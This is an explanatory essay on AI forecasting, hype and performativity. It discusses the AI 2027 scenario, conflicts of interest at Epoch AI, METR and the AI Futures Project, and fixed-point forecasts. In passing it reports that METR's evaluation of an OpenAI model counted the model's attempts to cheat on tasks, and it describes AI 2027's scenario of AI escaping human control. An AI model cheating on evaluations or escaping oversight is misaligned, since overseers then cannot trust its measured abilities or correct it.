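# How quantitative AI forecasters can respond to critiques of hype and self-fulfilling prediction

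## Why critics say AI forecasts shape the future they predict

An AI forecast is a published estimate of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences. Many forecasts include numbers, such as a probability, a date, or a growth rate. The most debated date is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition, but it usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can.

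Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make and use scientific knowledge and technology, object that AI forecasts can help cause what they predict. A widely read prediction that AGI will arrive in a certain year can draw money to the companies trying to build it, push other matters off a legislature's agenda, and convince people that nobody can change the outcome.

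The objection applies unevenly, because the organisations that publish AI forecasts do quite different work. Eight prominent sources of forecasts produce the following:

- Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes data and trend estimates on computing power, spending and the capability of AI models.
- METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete and plots the growth of that length over time.
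- The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios and builds models of when AI will pass given milestones.
- The Forecasting Research Institute collects probabilities from subject experts and from people with strong forecasting records, and compares them.
- Metaculus, a website, pools the probabilities that its registered users enter on public questions.
- AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when they expect machines to match people at various tasks.
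- The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks that a large group of scientists writes for governments.
- AI companies forecast their own field. Anthropic and OpenAI do so in essays, policy papers and their executives' public remarks.

### Hype, performativity and self-fulfilling forecasts

Hype consists of exaggerated promises about a technology that attract attention, money or political support. Performativity is the ability of a statement or model to change the thing it describes. An exaggerated promise may persuade nobody, while even a careful, accurate forecast may alter what happens.

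The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose work Ortmann (2026) retraces in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*. Austin noticed that a person who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, not reporting one. He later concluded that plain statements of fact are also acts, since they warn, reassure or inform somebody. An economist who announces that a bank is unstable means to describe the bank, but if depositors respond by withdrawing their money, the bank becomes less stable.

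Publishing a self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely, while publishing a self-defeating one makes it less likely. The standard self-fulfilling example is the bank run, which Ortmann takes from the sociologist Robert Merton. Reboot's podcast conversation about AI forecasting, *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, includes a possible self-defeating example from 2016, when predictions that strongly favoured Hillary Clinton may have persuaded some of her supporters that they did not need to vote. The interviewer admits that this is an explanation after the fact, and that nobody would volunteer that they stayed home because of a forecast.

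Moore's law is the best-known example outside AI. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, a pace he later relaxed to every two years. According to *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law*, a short history by the chip-equipment maker ASML, Moore had only extrapolated the current rate, and the industry later adopted that rate as a target. Mollick (2006) describes how companies based production goals on predictions made with the law, which reinforced its standing as a measure of progress. Moore himself came to agree, saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in Van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

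Moore's law could drive the chip industry because it gave firms a common timetable. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and a change to one step forces the firms that supply tools and materials for the others to change too. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, Brock compares the law to an act of Congress, which the leading institutions "legislated" because it helped them coordinate. The STS scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip made a similar point in 1998, in a passage that Hogan, Laser and Ongweso quote in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on prediction. They wrote that the prophecy had no power of its own and came true because "actors took up the prophecy and acted accordingly".

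Not everyone accepts this history. The writer Kevin Kelly holds that the pace was inherent in the materials of microelectronics, so people could do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. Mollick doubts that the law's record deserves the praise it gets. Nobody can test how much slower the industry would have moved without Moore's article. Insiders' accounts of their own planning are good evidence that the forecast became a target, but weak evidence of how much difference the target made.

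AI forecasts fit the pattern only loosely. A supplier could learn roughly what to deliver and when from the chip timetable, but not from a median date for AGI (the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance). A trend line for computing power or task length fits better, since a laboratory could adopt the next point on the curve as its goal for the year.

### Being used, having an effect, and coming true

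"Forecasts shape the future" can mean several things, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie worked out a useful way to separate them in his studies of finance. The basic claim in MacKenzie (2006), *Is Economics Performative?*, is that economics acts on the world rather than merely describing it. His typology, which Ortmann sets out, distinguishes the ways this can happen. The invented examples in the table all concern one imaginary forecast, that AI coding agents will greatly speed up AI research in 2027.

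| MacKenzie's term | What happens | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic performativity | People use the forecast | A ministry quotes the date in a briefing paper and carries on as before |
| Effective performativity | Using the forecast makes a difference to events | The ministry hires staff to test coding agents, though research speeds up no sooner or later |
| Barnesian performativity (after the sociologist Barry Barnes) | Using the forecast makes the world more like it | Investors read the forecast, pay for better coding agents, and research speeds up on schedule |
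| Counterperformativity | Using the forecast makes the world less like it | Alarmed legislators restrict automated research, and the speed-up comes late |

MacKenzie's main example of the Barnesian kind is the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula published in the 1970s for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Traders carried sheets of prices computed from the formula into the trading pit. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that the theory succeeded without having discovered an existing price pattern. Markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, and traders used it for arbitrage, buying options priced below the formula's value and selling those priced above it, which pulled prices towards the formula.

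Other theories were influential without coming true in this way. Healy (2006), reviewing MacKenzie's book on finance, points to the capital asset pricing model, which relates the expected return on a share to its sensitivity to the whole market. Investors adopted its vocabulary and judged fund managers by it, yet the model fitted the data only fairly well, and using it did not improve the fit. Healy also describes two versions of the performativity thesis that are not worth defending. The first is trivially true, since markets consist of what people do and so ideas about markets enter into them. The second is what MacKenzie himself calls the "crude claim" that any formula could have made itself true if people with enough authority had proposed it. The interesting cases lie between these extremes, and each needs its own evidence.

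Ortmann finds one distinction in the typology blurred, because it is hard to see how anyone could "use" a theory in MacKenzie's generic sense without some effect. Traders are part of the market, so when they switch to a new model, the market has already changed. He proposes a simpler distinction, in which a claim is generically performative if it has any impact on the world, and reflexively performative if it affects what it is about in a way that bears on whether the claim is true.

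This distinction matters to forecasters because only reflexive effects, which include self-fulfilling and self-defeating ones, can make a probability wrong once it is published. Other effects can still do harm. For example, a forecast that frightens a government into passing a bad law may have no effect on when AGI arrives, and an accuracy score would not measure that harm.

### What expectations do for a technology

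The critique of AI forecasts draws on the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies that examines the effects promises about a technology have before it exists. Investors have to decide whether to fund the technology, engineers whether to work on it, and officials whether to regulate it, all before they can inspect a product. A shared vision gives them something to agree on. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, draws on this field's finding that vague technologies support more expectations than specific ones do. If insulin failed to do its one job, its backers would have no other use to promise, whereas backers of a technology that might do almost anything, such as AGI, can change the promise and carry on after a disappointment.

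The claim that forecasts shape the future is not necessarily a criticism. Citing Nik Brown and Mike Michael, Hogan and colleagues say the sociology of expectations treats predictions as practical tools and a necessary part of developing a technology. They contrast this approach with that of Sheila Jasanoff, who accuses designers and officials of deliberately ignoring how ambiguous predictions are. They also urge scholars to investigate whether, how and with what effect predictions are performative, rather than assume that they are.

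In August 2025, Belsunces Gonçalves argued that AGI is a case of "deep hype". Ordinary hype centres on a particular product or breakthrough, rises quickly and often ends in disappointment. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, which makes the promise "nearly impossible to verify in the present" and lets its promoters keep raising money and holding attention for much longer. In his view, such a promise is believable because of a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined thing that people don't recognise as fiction because scientists and engineers present it in white papers, prototypes and technical documents.

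He bases his argument on statements by people who lead or fund the industry, which he groups by the uncertainty the speakers exploit. Some uncertainties are about the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. Others are about its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. In his view, warnings of catastrophe and promises of abundance both present AGI as urgent and unavoidable, and the people building it as the ones who should be in charge of it.

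The part of the argument that touches forecasters most closely concerns dates. Belsunces Gonçalves lists several:

- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028 in an estimate he made in 2011.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said a month later that AGI could come as early as 2026, or much later.
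- Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said in June 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030.

Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifting timelines like these often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure, and that they keep investors focused on a goal that is always moving further away. The suspicion is reasonable, given what these men stand to gain. But he does not compare the dates with funding rounds, as a test of the claim would require, and the predicted dates have hardly moved later. The year Legg predicted in 2011 falls between the years that Amodei and Hassabis named more than a decade later.

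His targets are executives and venture capitalists, and only part of his criticism applies to professional forecasters. When they attach a probability to a date and a clear criterion, anyone can check the forecast when the date arrives, and people who promote deep hype avoid making claims that can be checked this way. His point about borrowed authority applies better to forecasters, because a number backed by a model looks like a finding, and a reader may not notice how much of it rests on judgement.

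### The case of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's policy team, founded the project after leaving the company in 2024. He had some standing as a forecaster because his 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", had held up unusually well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-writers, summarizes the plot. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research, and AI passes human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, the two countries race, and both neglect safety. The story then splits into two endings, one of them catastrophic. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median for this "intelligence explosion" had moved from 2027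 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

Soon after the forecast's release, Saffron Huang wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Huang studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, which makes forecasts of its own. She developed her objection in the Reboot conversation. She argued that the writers, by advertising their research and forecasting credentials, led readers, especially those new to the subject, to think the near-term story was more or less inevitable. The writers said in a footnote that they did not want the story to happen, and she asked why they had not pointed out where somebody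 could change its course.

Several of Huang's complaints are about how the scenario is presented. She says the narrative is so smooth that a sceptical reader cannot easily tell which claims rest on which research. Its charts draw one line through a very wide range of uncertainty, and readers remember the line. Large institutions act as single characters, and the ending depends on which way a committee of ten splits six to four, which leaves nearly everyone else with nothing to do. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario depressing, and Huang asked whether that was useful. She would have preferred the same research to be presented as an explanation of the main drivers of AI progress and what people could do to change them.

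She also described how such a forecast could fulfil itself. In venture capital, excitement about a product attracts money, and the product wins its market because of that money. A forecast of a general trend, rather than a precise event, is easy to fulfil in the same way if it shapes enough of the discussion.

In the conversation, Huang says Kokotajlo replied to her online that he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but did not expect to have that much influence. He said the team would later publish a positive vision and policy recommendations, which people would understand better once they had seen where things were heading by default. He also assumed that there are "no adults in the room", so he preferred a broad public discussion to persuading a few powerful people in private. Huang thought that made sense, but that he probably underrated his own influence. She asked why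 the team had not waited to release the scenario and recommendations together.

The disagreement about influence is factual, and neither side estimated how large that influence was. The writers plainly hoped to affect what people thought. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, they wanted to make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. They could succeed at that without changing when AGI arrives. Kokotajlo's reply is most convincing if he meant the pace of research at the leading companies, which had strong reasons to hurry before he wrote anything. It is much less convincing about legislators or the general public, whom the scenario was partly meant to reach.

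Huang seems to have the stronger argument about the order of publication. Readers who see only the default path can't tell which parts of it the writers think people could change, and some will never see the sequel. Her charge of inevitability is harder to sustain against everything the team published, since the team gave later medians and said that events might go faster or slower. The charge works better as a description of what many readers would take away from a story with specific dates and a confident narrator. Her interviewer disliked the format but came to think that a narrative at least shows a path, which a bare probability does not.

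### Critics who object to prediction itself

Better forecasting practice would not satisfy everyone. Huang says she would rather have a good explanatory model than be accurate about the year something happens, and that she prefers to see the future as constructed, not predicted. Her example is a Metaculus question on whether machines will match humans by 2040. The test is whether an AI can answer exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science as well as three graduate students can. A "yes" might mean that machines had improved a great deal or that students had got worse, and no one could tell which from the probability alone. She accepts that forecasts are useful for narrow, well-defined events such as elections.

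Hogan and colleagues go further. They find a certain arrogance in the claim to foresee how complex societies will develop, and say nobody can know that a given event will play out in a given way. Most forecasters would agree that such certainty is impossible, which is why they publish probabilities. The worry about power is harder to answer, because predictions can reinforce the views of whoever is already dominant, and a well-calibrated prediction could do this as easily as a bad one.

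Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reject forecasting altogether for scenarios in which AI escapes human control. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that the possible futures are too open for anyone to reduce to a manageable set of scenarios to assess, let alone attach a prognosis. They call such scenarios "highly performative" and want attention to move to how companies and governments build and use AI now, including the market power of large technology firms. Their sample came from a search of two academic databases in September 2024, so it provides little evidence about the quality of the forecasts that institutes publish on their own websites, and none about *AI 2027*. But their main argument is about what anyone can know and where attention ought to go, so in their view even a forecaster who discloses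 every interest and publishes every assumption is directing public attention to the wrong subject.

Other demands leave the numbers in place. Forecasters can meet them with reflexive practices, meaning routines by which they examine and report their own position in, and effect on, what they forecast. Four such demands run through the criticism:

1. Say who is forecasting, what they stand to gain, and for whom they are writing. Hogan and colleagues ask whose interests a prediction serves, and Huang could not work out who the audience for *AI 2027* was.
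2. Treat publication as an event that may change the outcome. A forecaster can try to estimate the size and direction of the change, and can ask whether any forecast would still be right after people had reacted to it (a fixed point).
3. Show where the future could branch and who could make it do so. Huang and her interviewer wanted to see different outcomes tied to different actions. Probabilities for each decision, several scenarios, and an honest record of where forecasters disagree would all make a single line look less like fate.
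4. Keep what the forecaster expects apart from what the forecaster wants, and publish both. Huang's interviewer came back to this repeatedly: having read the whole of *AI 2027*, she still did not know what its writers would like people to do.

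## Disclosing stakes and intended audiences

The critics' first demand, that forecasters disclose their stakes and intended audiences, is the simplest to meet. Medicine and public administration have long had rules about conflicts of interest, meaning situations in which a secondary interest, such as money, promotion or loyalty to a friend, might sway someone's professional judgement. Having such an interest is not misconduct. A forecaster who owns shares in a chip company may well be right about chips, but readers who know about the shares can check the reasoning more closely.

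A stake is anything a forecaster gains or loses depending on a forecast's conclusions or how people receive them. It can be money, access, reputation or a cause. An institute that raises donations by warning about AI has a stake in short timelines even if none of its staff own shares in AI companies.

### What a useful disclosure contains

A forecaster can cover most of the ground with eight items:

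- Funders, with amounts, dates and any say they have over publication.
- Investments, both the organisation's and the authors' own. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder, has a broad definition to borrow. UKRI's *Conflicts of interests* counts shareholdings, consultancy, one-off fees and travel payments, and also covers people closely associated with someone who has a financial interest.
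- Employment history, including any agreement that limits what a former employee may say. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy requires staff who investigate grants to list former employers, mentors, partners and close friends where these overlap with their work, and to update the list every year.
- Model access that companies have granted, such as free use, early versions or private data, and what the companies may veto in return.
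- Policy commitments, meaning laws or measures the forecaster has campaigned for.
- Intended readers.
- The decisions those readers could use the forecast to make.
- Uses the forecast does not support.

Here is how a statement might read for an invented forecast by an invented group:

> Northgate Forecasts gives a 35% chance that, by the end of 2029, AI agents will settle most written complaints to large British banks without human help. A charity, the Aldous Trust, paid £80,000 for this work and had no say over its contents. One of our three authors owns about £20,000 of shares in a company that sells such agents. Another worked there until last year and may not discuss its unreleased products. The company lent us a new model for six weeks. It could remove confidential details from our report, but not conclusions, and it removed one figure on running costs. We have asked Parliament to guarantee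 customers a human hearing and still want it to. We wrote this report for regulators and bank managers who must decide by spring how many complaints staff to train. The forecast does not support estimates of job losses across finance, or decisions to buy or sell shares.

The amounts and the deleted figure are the useful part because they help the reader judge the 35%. A statement such as "Some authors have links to industry" would be equally true but would not help.

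### What the AI Futures Project discloses

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page for *AI 2027* has short biographies of five staff. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety measures. Jonas Vollmer, the chief operating officer, also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and charitable foundation. Both facts belong in a disclosure, but the project lists them as career history, alongside fellowships and earlier jobs. On that page, the project does not name its funders or disclose whether the fund held anything that would gain value if investors came to expect very fast AI progress.

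The AI Futures Project has since become more open about its funding. On an earlier version of its site, it said only that charitable donations and grants paid for all its work. It now names its main sources as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "a major individual donor". The fund distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, mostly to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The individual donor remains anonymous, so readers cannot judge that donor's interests.

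Daniel Kokotajlo's finances are a harder case. When he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, says this put millions of dollars of equity at risk. According to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, the equity at risk was worth about $2 million, and as of May 2024 he had kept what he had already earned. His refusal is good evidence that he cares about more than money. But if he still owned the equity when *AI 2027* came out, he also had a financial interest in OpenAI's success. Neither of the project's pages mentions the equity, though one sentence saying whether he still owned it would be enough.

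The project is now explicit about its policy position. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the project was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The project's site describes the resulting scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as an illustration of its recommendation to US policymakers. That commitment came fifteen months after *AI 2027*, but it gives the group a stake in any forecast it publishes from now on, because a forecast of slow, harmless progress would weaken the case for delay.

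Huang could not work out who *AI 2027* was for, and the project's own list of audiences does not help much. On a donation page, *AI Futures Project*, the group says it hopes to help policymakers, AI companies, entrepreneurs, safety researchers and the general public. These readers face very different decisions. A legislator might be deciding whether to fund a testing agency, and a student whether to change degree, but the writers do not say which of these decisions the scenario can support.

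The team does state one important limit, but oddly puts it on the *About Us* page, in a description of a wargame it runs for officials, journalists and AI researchers. The game starts in April 2027 of the story because that is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Readers of the scenario needed that warning more than the game's players did, since the loss of control and both endings come after that date.

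### Interests held and interests served

The critic SE Gyges argues that *AI 2027* works as an investor pitch for OpenAI, a complaint that a list of shareholdings would not answer. The company that leads the race in the story, "OpenBrain", closely resembles OpenAI. The plot depends on AI coding assistants greatly speeding up research, computing power deciding who wins, and the leader's rivals falling behind. Gyges thinks most of the shakier assumptions would be worth at least a hundred billion dollars to OpenAI if they were true. In one ending, the American government closes the trailing companies' projects and sells most of their computing power to the leader.

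Gyges suggests that Kokotajlo absorbed OpenAI's view of the world during his years there, when he thought about AI as a race and how the company could win it. Gyges does not accuse the writers of taking money to make their claims. Well-meaning people can become so immersed in a persuasive story that they stop noticing whose interests it serves.

A defender of the scenario replied that the writers hope their story will not come true, and that Kokotajlo left OpenAI because of his concerns about safety. The defender added that the plot would work with another company in the lead, and that the danger it describes comes from racing ahead with an AI that nobody has made safe. Gyges answered that resigning over one serious disagreement does not prove that a person's other assumptions came from outside the company. The defender also pointed out that Gyges had misread a 50% boost to research as meaning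 that OpenBrain would move 50% faster than its competitors, when the scenario compares OpenBrain with the same company working without AI assistants. Gyges conceded the error but still thought the boost implausible.

Distinguishing a forecaster's own interests from the interests a forecast serves resolves much of this dispute. A forecaster's interests are what they personally stand to gain or lose, while a forecast serves anyone who benefits when readers believe it. If a retired engineer with no investments predicts soaring demand for chips, the forecast serves chipmakers even though the engineer has no stake in it. The same prediction is more credible from someone who has bet against chip shares, because it runs against their financial interest.

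Gyges makes a good case that the scenario's premises served OpenAI, at least with investors who read the growth story and ignored the ending. The case about the writers' motives is much weaker. Few people promoting a company would write that its product kills its customers, and the project's later plan to slow research and spread power across more companies would hurt any company that hoped to win outright. Kokotajlo's years at OpenAI may have shaped his assumptions, but they also gave him knowledge that outsiders lack. His work history doesn't show which influence was stronger, so readers can only find out whether the assumptions are wrong by examining them.

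Forecasters should disclose both the interests they hold and the interests their forecast serves. They can list the first kind. To identify the second, they have to ask who would profit if everyone believed the forecast, and then report the answer. *AI 2027* could have included a sentence admitting that its view of the next two years would please investors in the leading AI company, and explaining why the writers believed it anyway.

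### How Epoch AI came to disclose OpenAI's funding late

Epoch AI was criticized over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. Forecasters use scores on such tests as evidence of how fast AI is improving, so it matters who paid for the test and who has seen the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's role in funding FrontierMath became public only when the company announced its o3 model's record score on it.

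The fullest account of what happened is Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which gives this sequence:

1. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. It owned them and had both the problems and the solutions, apart from a set that Epoch planned to hold back. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement publicly.
2. Epoch asked for permission before it launched the benchmark in November 2024, but did not have it in time for the launch.
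3. Permission came shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch then updated its paper and named OpenAI as a partner, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.
4. After contributors, researchers and members of the public raised concerns, Epoch published those terms as well.

The contract explains only part of the delay, because it still allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work. Many of them did not know, and some might have refused to write problems that could help a company improve its models. Epoch acknowledged that it should have told them more systematically, and promised to inform all future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

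Epoch's main safeguard was a set of 50 problems that OpenAI would receive without the solutions, so that Epoch could test models on problems whose answers no developer had. But Epoch was still finalising the set when it published its explanation, so the safeguard came too late for readers of the o3 announcement. Neither account contains evidence that OpenAI misused the problems it had. The damage was that outsiders had to take a record score partly on trust without knowing it.

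Epoch signed a contract that let its sponsor decide when readers could learn the sponsor's name, so Epoch could not guarantee timely disclosure, whatever its intentions. A forecaster can avoid this by refusing such a clause or by postponing publication until the sponsor agrees to be named.

Epoch AI's disclosure is now far better. Its funding page lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts and dates. These total about $50 million since 2022, of which about $48 million came from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Epoch also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, for government bodies, and for the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. It gives no prices for these contracts and may omit those below $30,000.

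The same page discloses that Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch explains that the gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This reasoning is sensible, but the investments mean that Epoch profits if AI booms, and a widely read estimate of rising demand for chips could contribute slightly to a boom. The effect is probably tiny, and the disclosure lets readers judge that for themselves.

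Epoch says it does not lobby or recommend policies, though it will point out what a policy would do. It prefers to work with partners who make important decisions about AI, especially in government. This gives a fair idea of its general audience, but Epoch would still need to state in each publication which decision the work could inform.

### METR's rules on payment and access

METR avoids some conflicts of interest altogether. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and relies on donations, with a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. Its policy is to reduce other conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments of companies.

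METR's rule on donations has become stricter. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it would take money from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Barnes had worked at OpenAI, and in a later forum discussion she said that she had sold all her equity in the company to limit any real or perceived conflict. She also disclosed that she had signed a non-disparagement clause when she left.

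METR still depends on AI companies for access to their models. The companies give it free use of them, which it describes as significant, for evaluations and other research. METR's *Featured Research* page labels each risk assessment "Partnership" or "No company involvement", and 19 of the 22 listed are partnerships. The other three assess Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR needs a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased American model, and a company that disliked its conclusions could decline next time.

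In an unusually frank disclosure at the top of its post evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

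This covers the last item on the checklist, which forecasters most often leave out. METR was just as careful with its numbers, and said none of them was a robust measurement. It estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if attempts to cheat counted as failures, and tasks of more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR based its judgement that the model was not far beyond the state of the art partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and a reader who knew about the approval clause could take it into account when weighing that judgement.

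Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as their counterparts are in larger, established industries. Payment would let evaluators grow without depending on donors, who have their own causes. But a company that pays an evaluator can threaten to stop. METR avoids that threat by not taking payment from the companies, but it struggles to match the salaries that AI companies offer the same researchers, which Barnes has described as a constraint on its work.

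The table compares what the three research groups state about themselves on the pages discussed above.

| Body | Who pays | Companies' involvement | Policy position | Details left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund, an anonymous donor, smaller gifts | Former employers in staff biographies | Recommends delaying superintelligence | The main individual donor's name; authors' investments |
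| Epoch AI | Named donors, almost all with amounts; contracts | Lists contracts with four AI companies | Makes no policy recommendations | Prices of contracts |
| METR | Named donors; a European AI Office contract | Free model access; partnership labels on assessments | Wants independent evidence about the risk of losing control of AI | Value of the free access |

### Companies, surveys and government reviews

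AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have a larger financial interest in AI forecasts than any other forecasters. They must pay for chips and data centres before they know what customers will spend on the resulting models, so they need investors to believe that later models will be much more valuable. Forecasts of fast progress support that belief. They also help the companies recruit researchers, persuade customers to sign up early, and encourage governments to treat them as strategically important. Some people who write or approve a company's forecasts also own equity in it, so they gain personally when its value rises.

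AI companies' interest in forecasts of danger is less clear. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, Kokotajlo and other former OpenAI employees signed a letter in June 2024 arguing that the leading companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. That would give the companies a reason to play down risks. But a warning can also help a company look careful, or justify rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. A company's warning about its own product therefore deserves some credit as a statement against interest, but less than if warnings could only lose the company money.

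An executive who writes an essay on AI progress would help readers by disclosing whether they own equity, whether the company is raising money that month, and whether it has given its investors the same forecast dates. A general notice that the company profits from AI would add little, because everyone already knows that.

The other four bodies mostly collect or review other people's judgements, so a statement about the organisation alone would miss many of the stakes. Some of the researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys work, or want to work, for the companies whose progress they are predicting. The Forecasting Research Institute has the same problem with its expert panels. Both organisations could ask respondents about their employers and shareholdings and report whether those with a stake give earlier dates. Many Metaculus users forecast under pseudonyms, so readers can see their forecasting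 records but not their jobs. The International AI Safety Report is clearly meant for governments, but governments have stakes too. Britain, which provides the report's secretariat, wants AI companies to invest there.

Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and AI Impacts also share a funder, Open Philanthropy. It chose groups whose approach it found promising, so agreement among them is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among groups that developed separately, even if the funder influenced none of their numbers.

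### Does disclosure help readers?

Disclosure can backfire, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could inspect the jar more closely, acted as advisers. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. One group of estimators learned that their adviser profited from high estimates.

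| Condition | Advisers' average suggestion | Estimators' average answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser paid for accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate by another $4.00. The estimators became more sceptical, since the gap between the advice and their answers grew from $3.35 to $6.02, but their answers still rose by $1.33. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate more to offset the scepticism they expect, and may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

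In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) found a different problem. Doctors discounted trials with disclosed industry funding, whether or not the methods were rigorous. The researchers sent 503 American internists summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funding source, and 269 replied. The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. But when a summary disclosed industry funding, the odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were about a third lower than when it mentioned no funding, and about half what they were when the funder was the National Institutes of Health.

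AI forecasting differs from both experiments. The advisers dealt with strangers in a laboratory, whereas a forecasting institute has less freedom to exaggerate because it has a reputation to lose and critics who read its methods. But its readers, unlike the estimators, may not know which way to adjust. An adviser paid for high estimates probably gives high ones, but it is much harder to say how far Epoch's share portfolio, or the AI Futures Project's campaign for delay, might shift a median date. The doctors were trained to assess trials, while a legislator reading a timeline may have only the funder's name to judge it by, and could dismiss sound work because OpenAI paid for it.

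Both results are reasons to put the data and method next to the disclosure, so that a suspicious reader can check them. The coin experiment is also a reason for forecasters to get rid of an interest where they can, as Barnes did with her shares, since readers then have nothing to correct for. An AI company cannot get rid of its interest in AI, but it can ask people with no shares in the company to make the same forecast independently, and publish their number beside its own.

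## Estimating how publication changes the outcome

In the 1920s, many people hoped to chart the economy with new statistical methods, but in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could publish a reliable economic forecast. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he thought a forecast with enough authority and reach would itself cause economic activity and so change the outcome. Astronomers don't have this problem, because their predictions don't affect when an eclipse happens, but Morgenstern believed that everyone who makes predictions about society does.

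If a forecaster adjusts a figure to allow for how people will react to it, they will react to the adjusted figure instead, so each adjustment seems to require another. Suppose an analyst expects grain to cost £200 a tonne next year, but knows that farmers who read that figure will plant more and push the price down to £180. If she publishes £180 instead, they will plant less than they would have at £200, and the price may end up at £190.

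### Forecasts that stay true after publication

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued in a 1954 paper on prices that a forecaster can, in principle, find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes. Herbert Simon made the same argument in a paper that year about elections in which voters flock to the favourite or rally to the underdog. If the price of grain falls by 50p for every extra pound in the forecast, as in the example above, the analyst should publish about £187, because the price will then be about £187.

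Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a response function, R. If a forecaster publishes the probability p for an outcome, the chance of that outcome becomes R(p). The forecast stays true if p = R(p), which makes p a fixed point of R.

A graph can show why a fixed point exists. The published forecast runs along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side, both from 0 to 100%. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the two are equal. The response curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no chance can be lower than zero, and ends on or below it, because no chance can exceed 100%. The curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, provided only that it is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the resulting chance.

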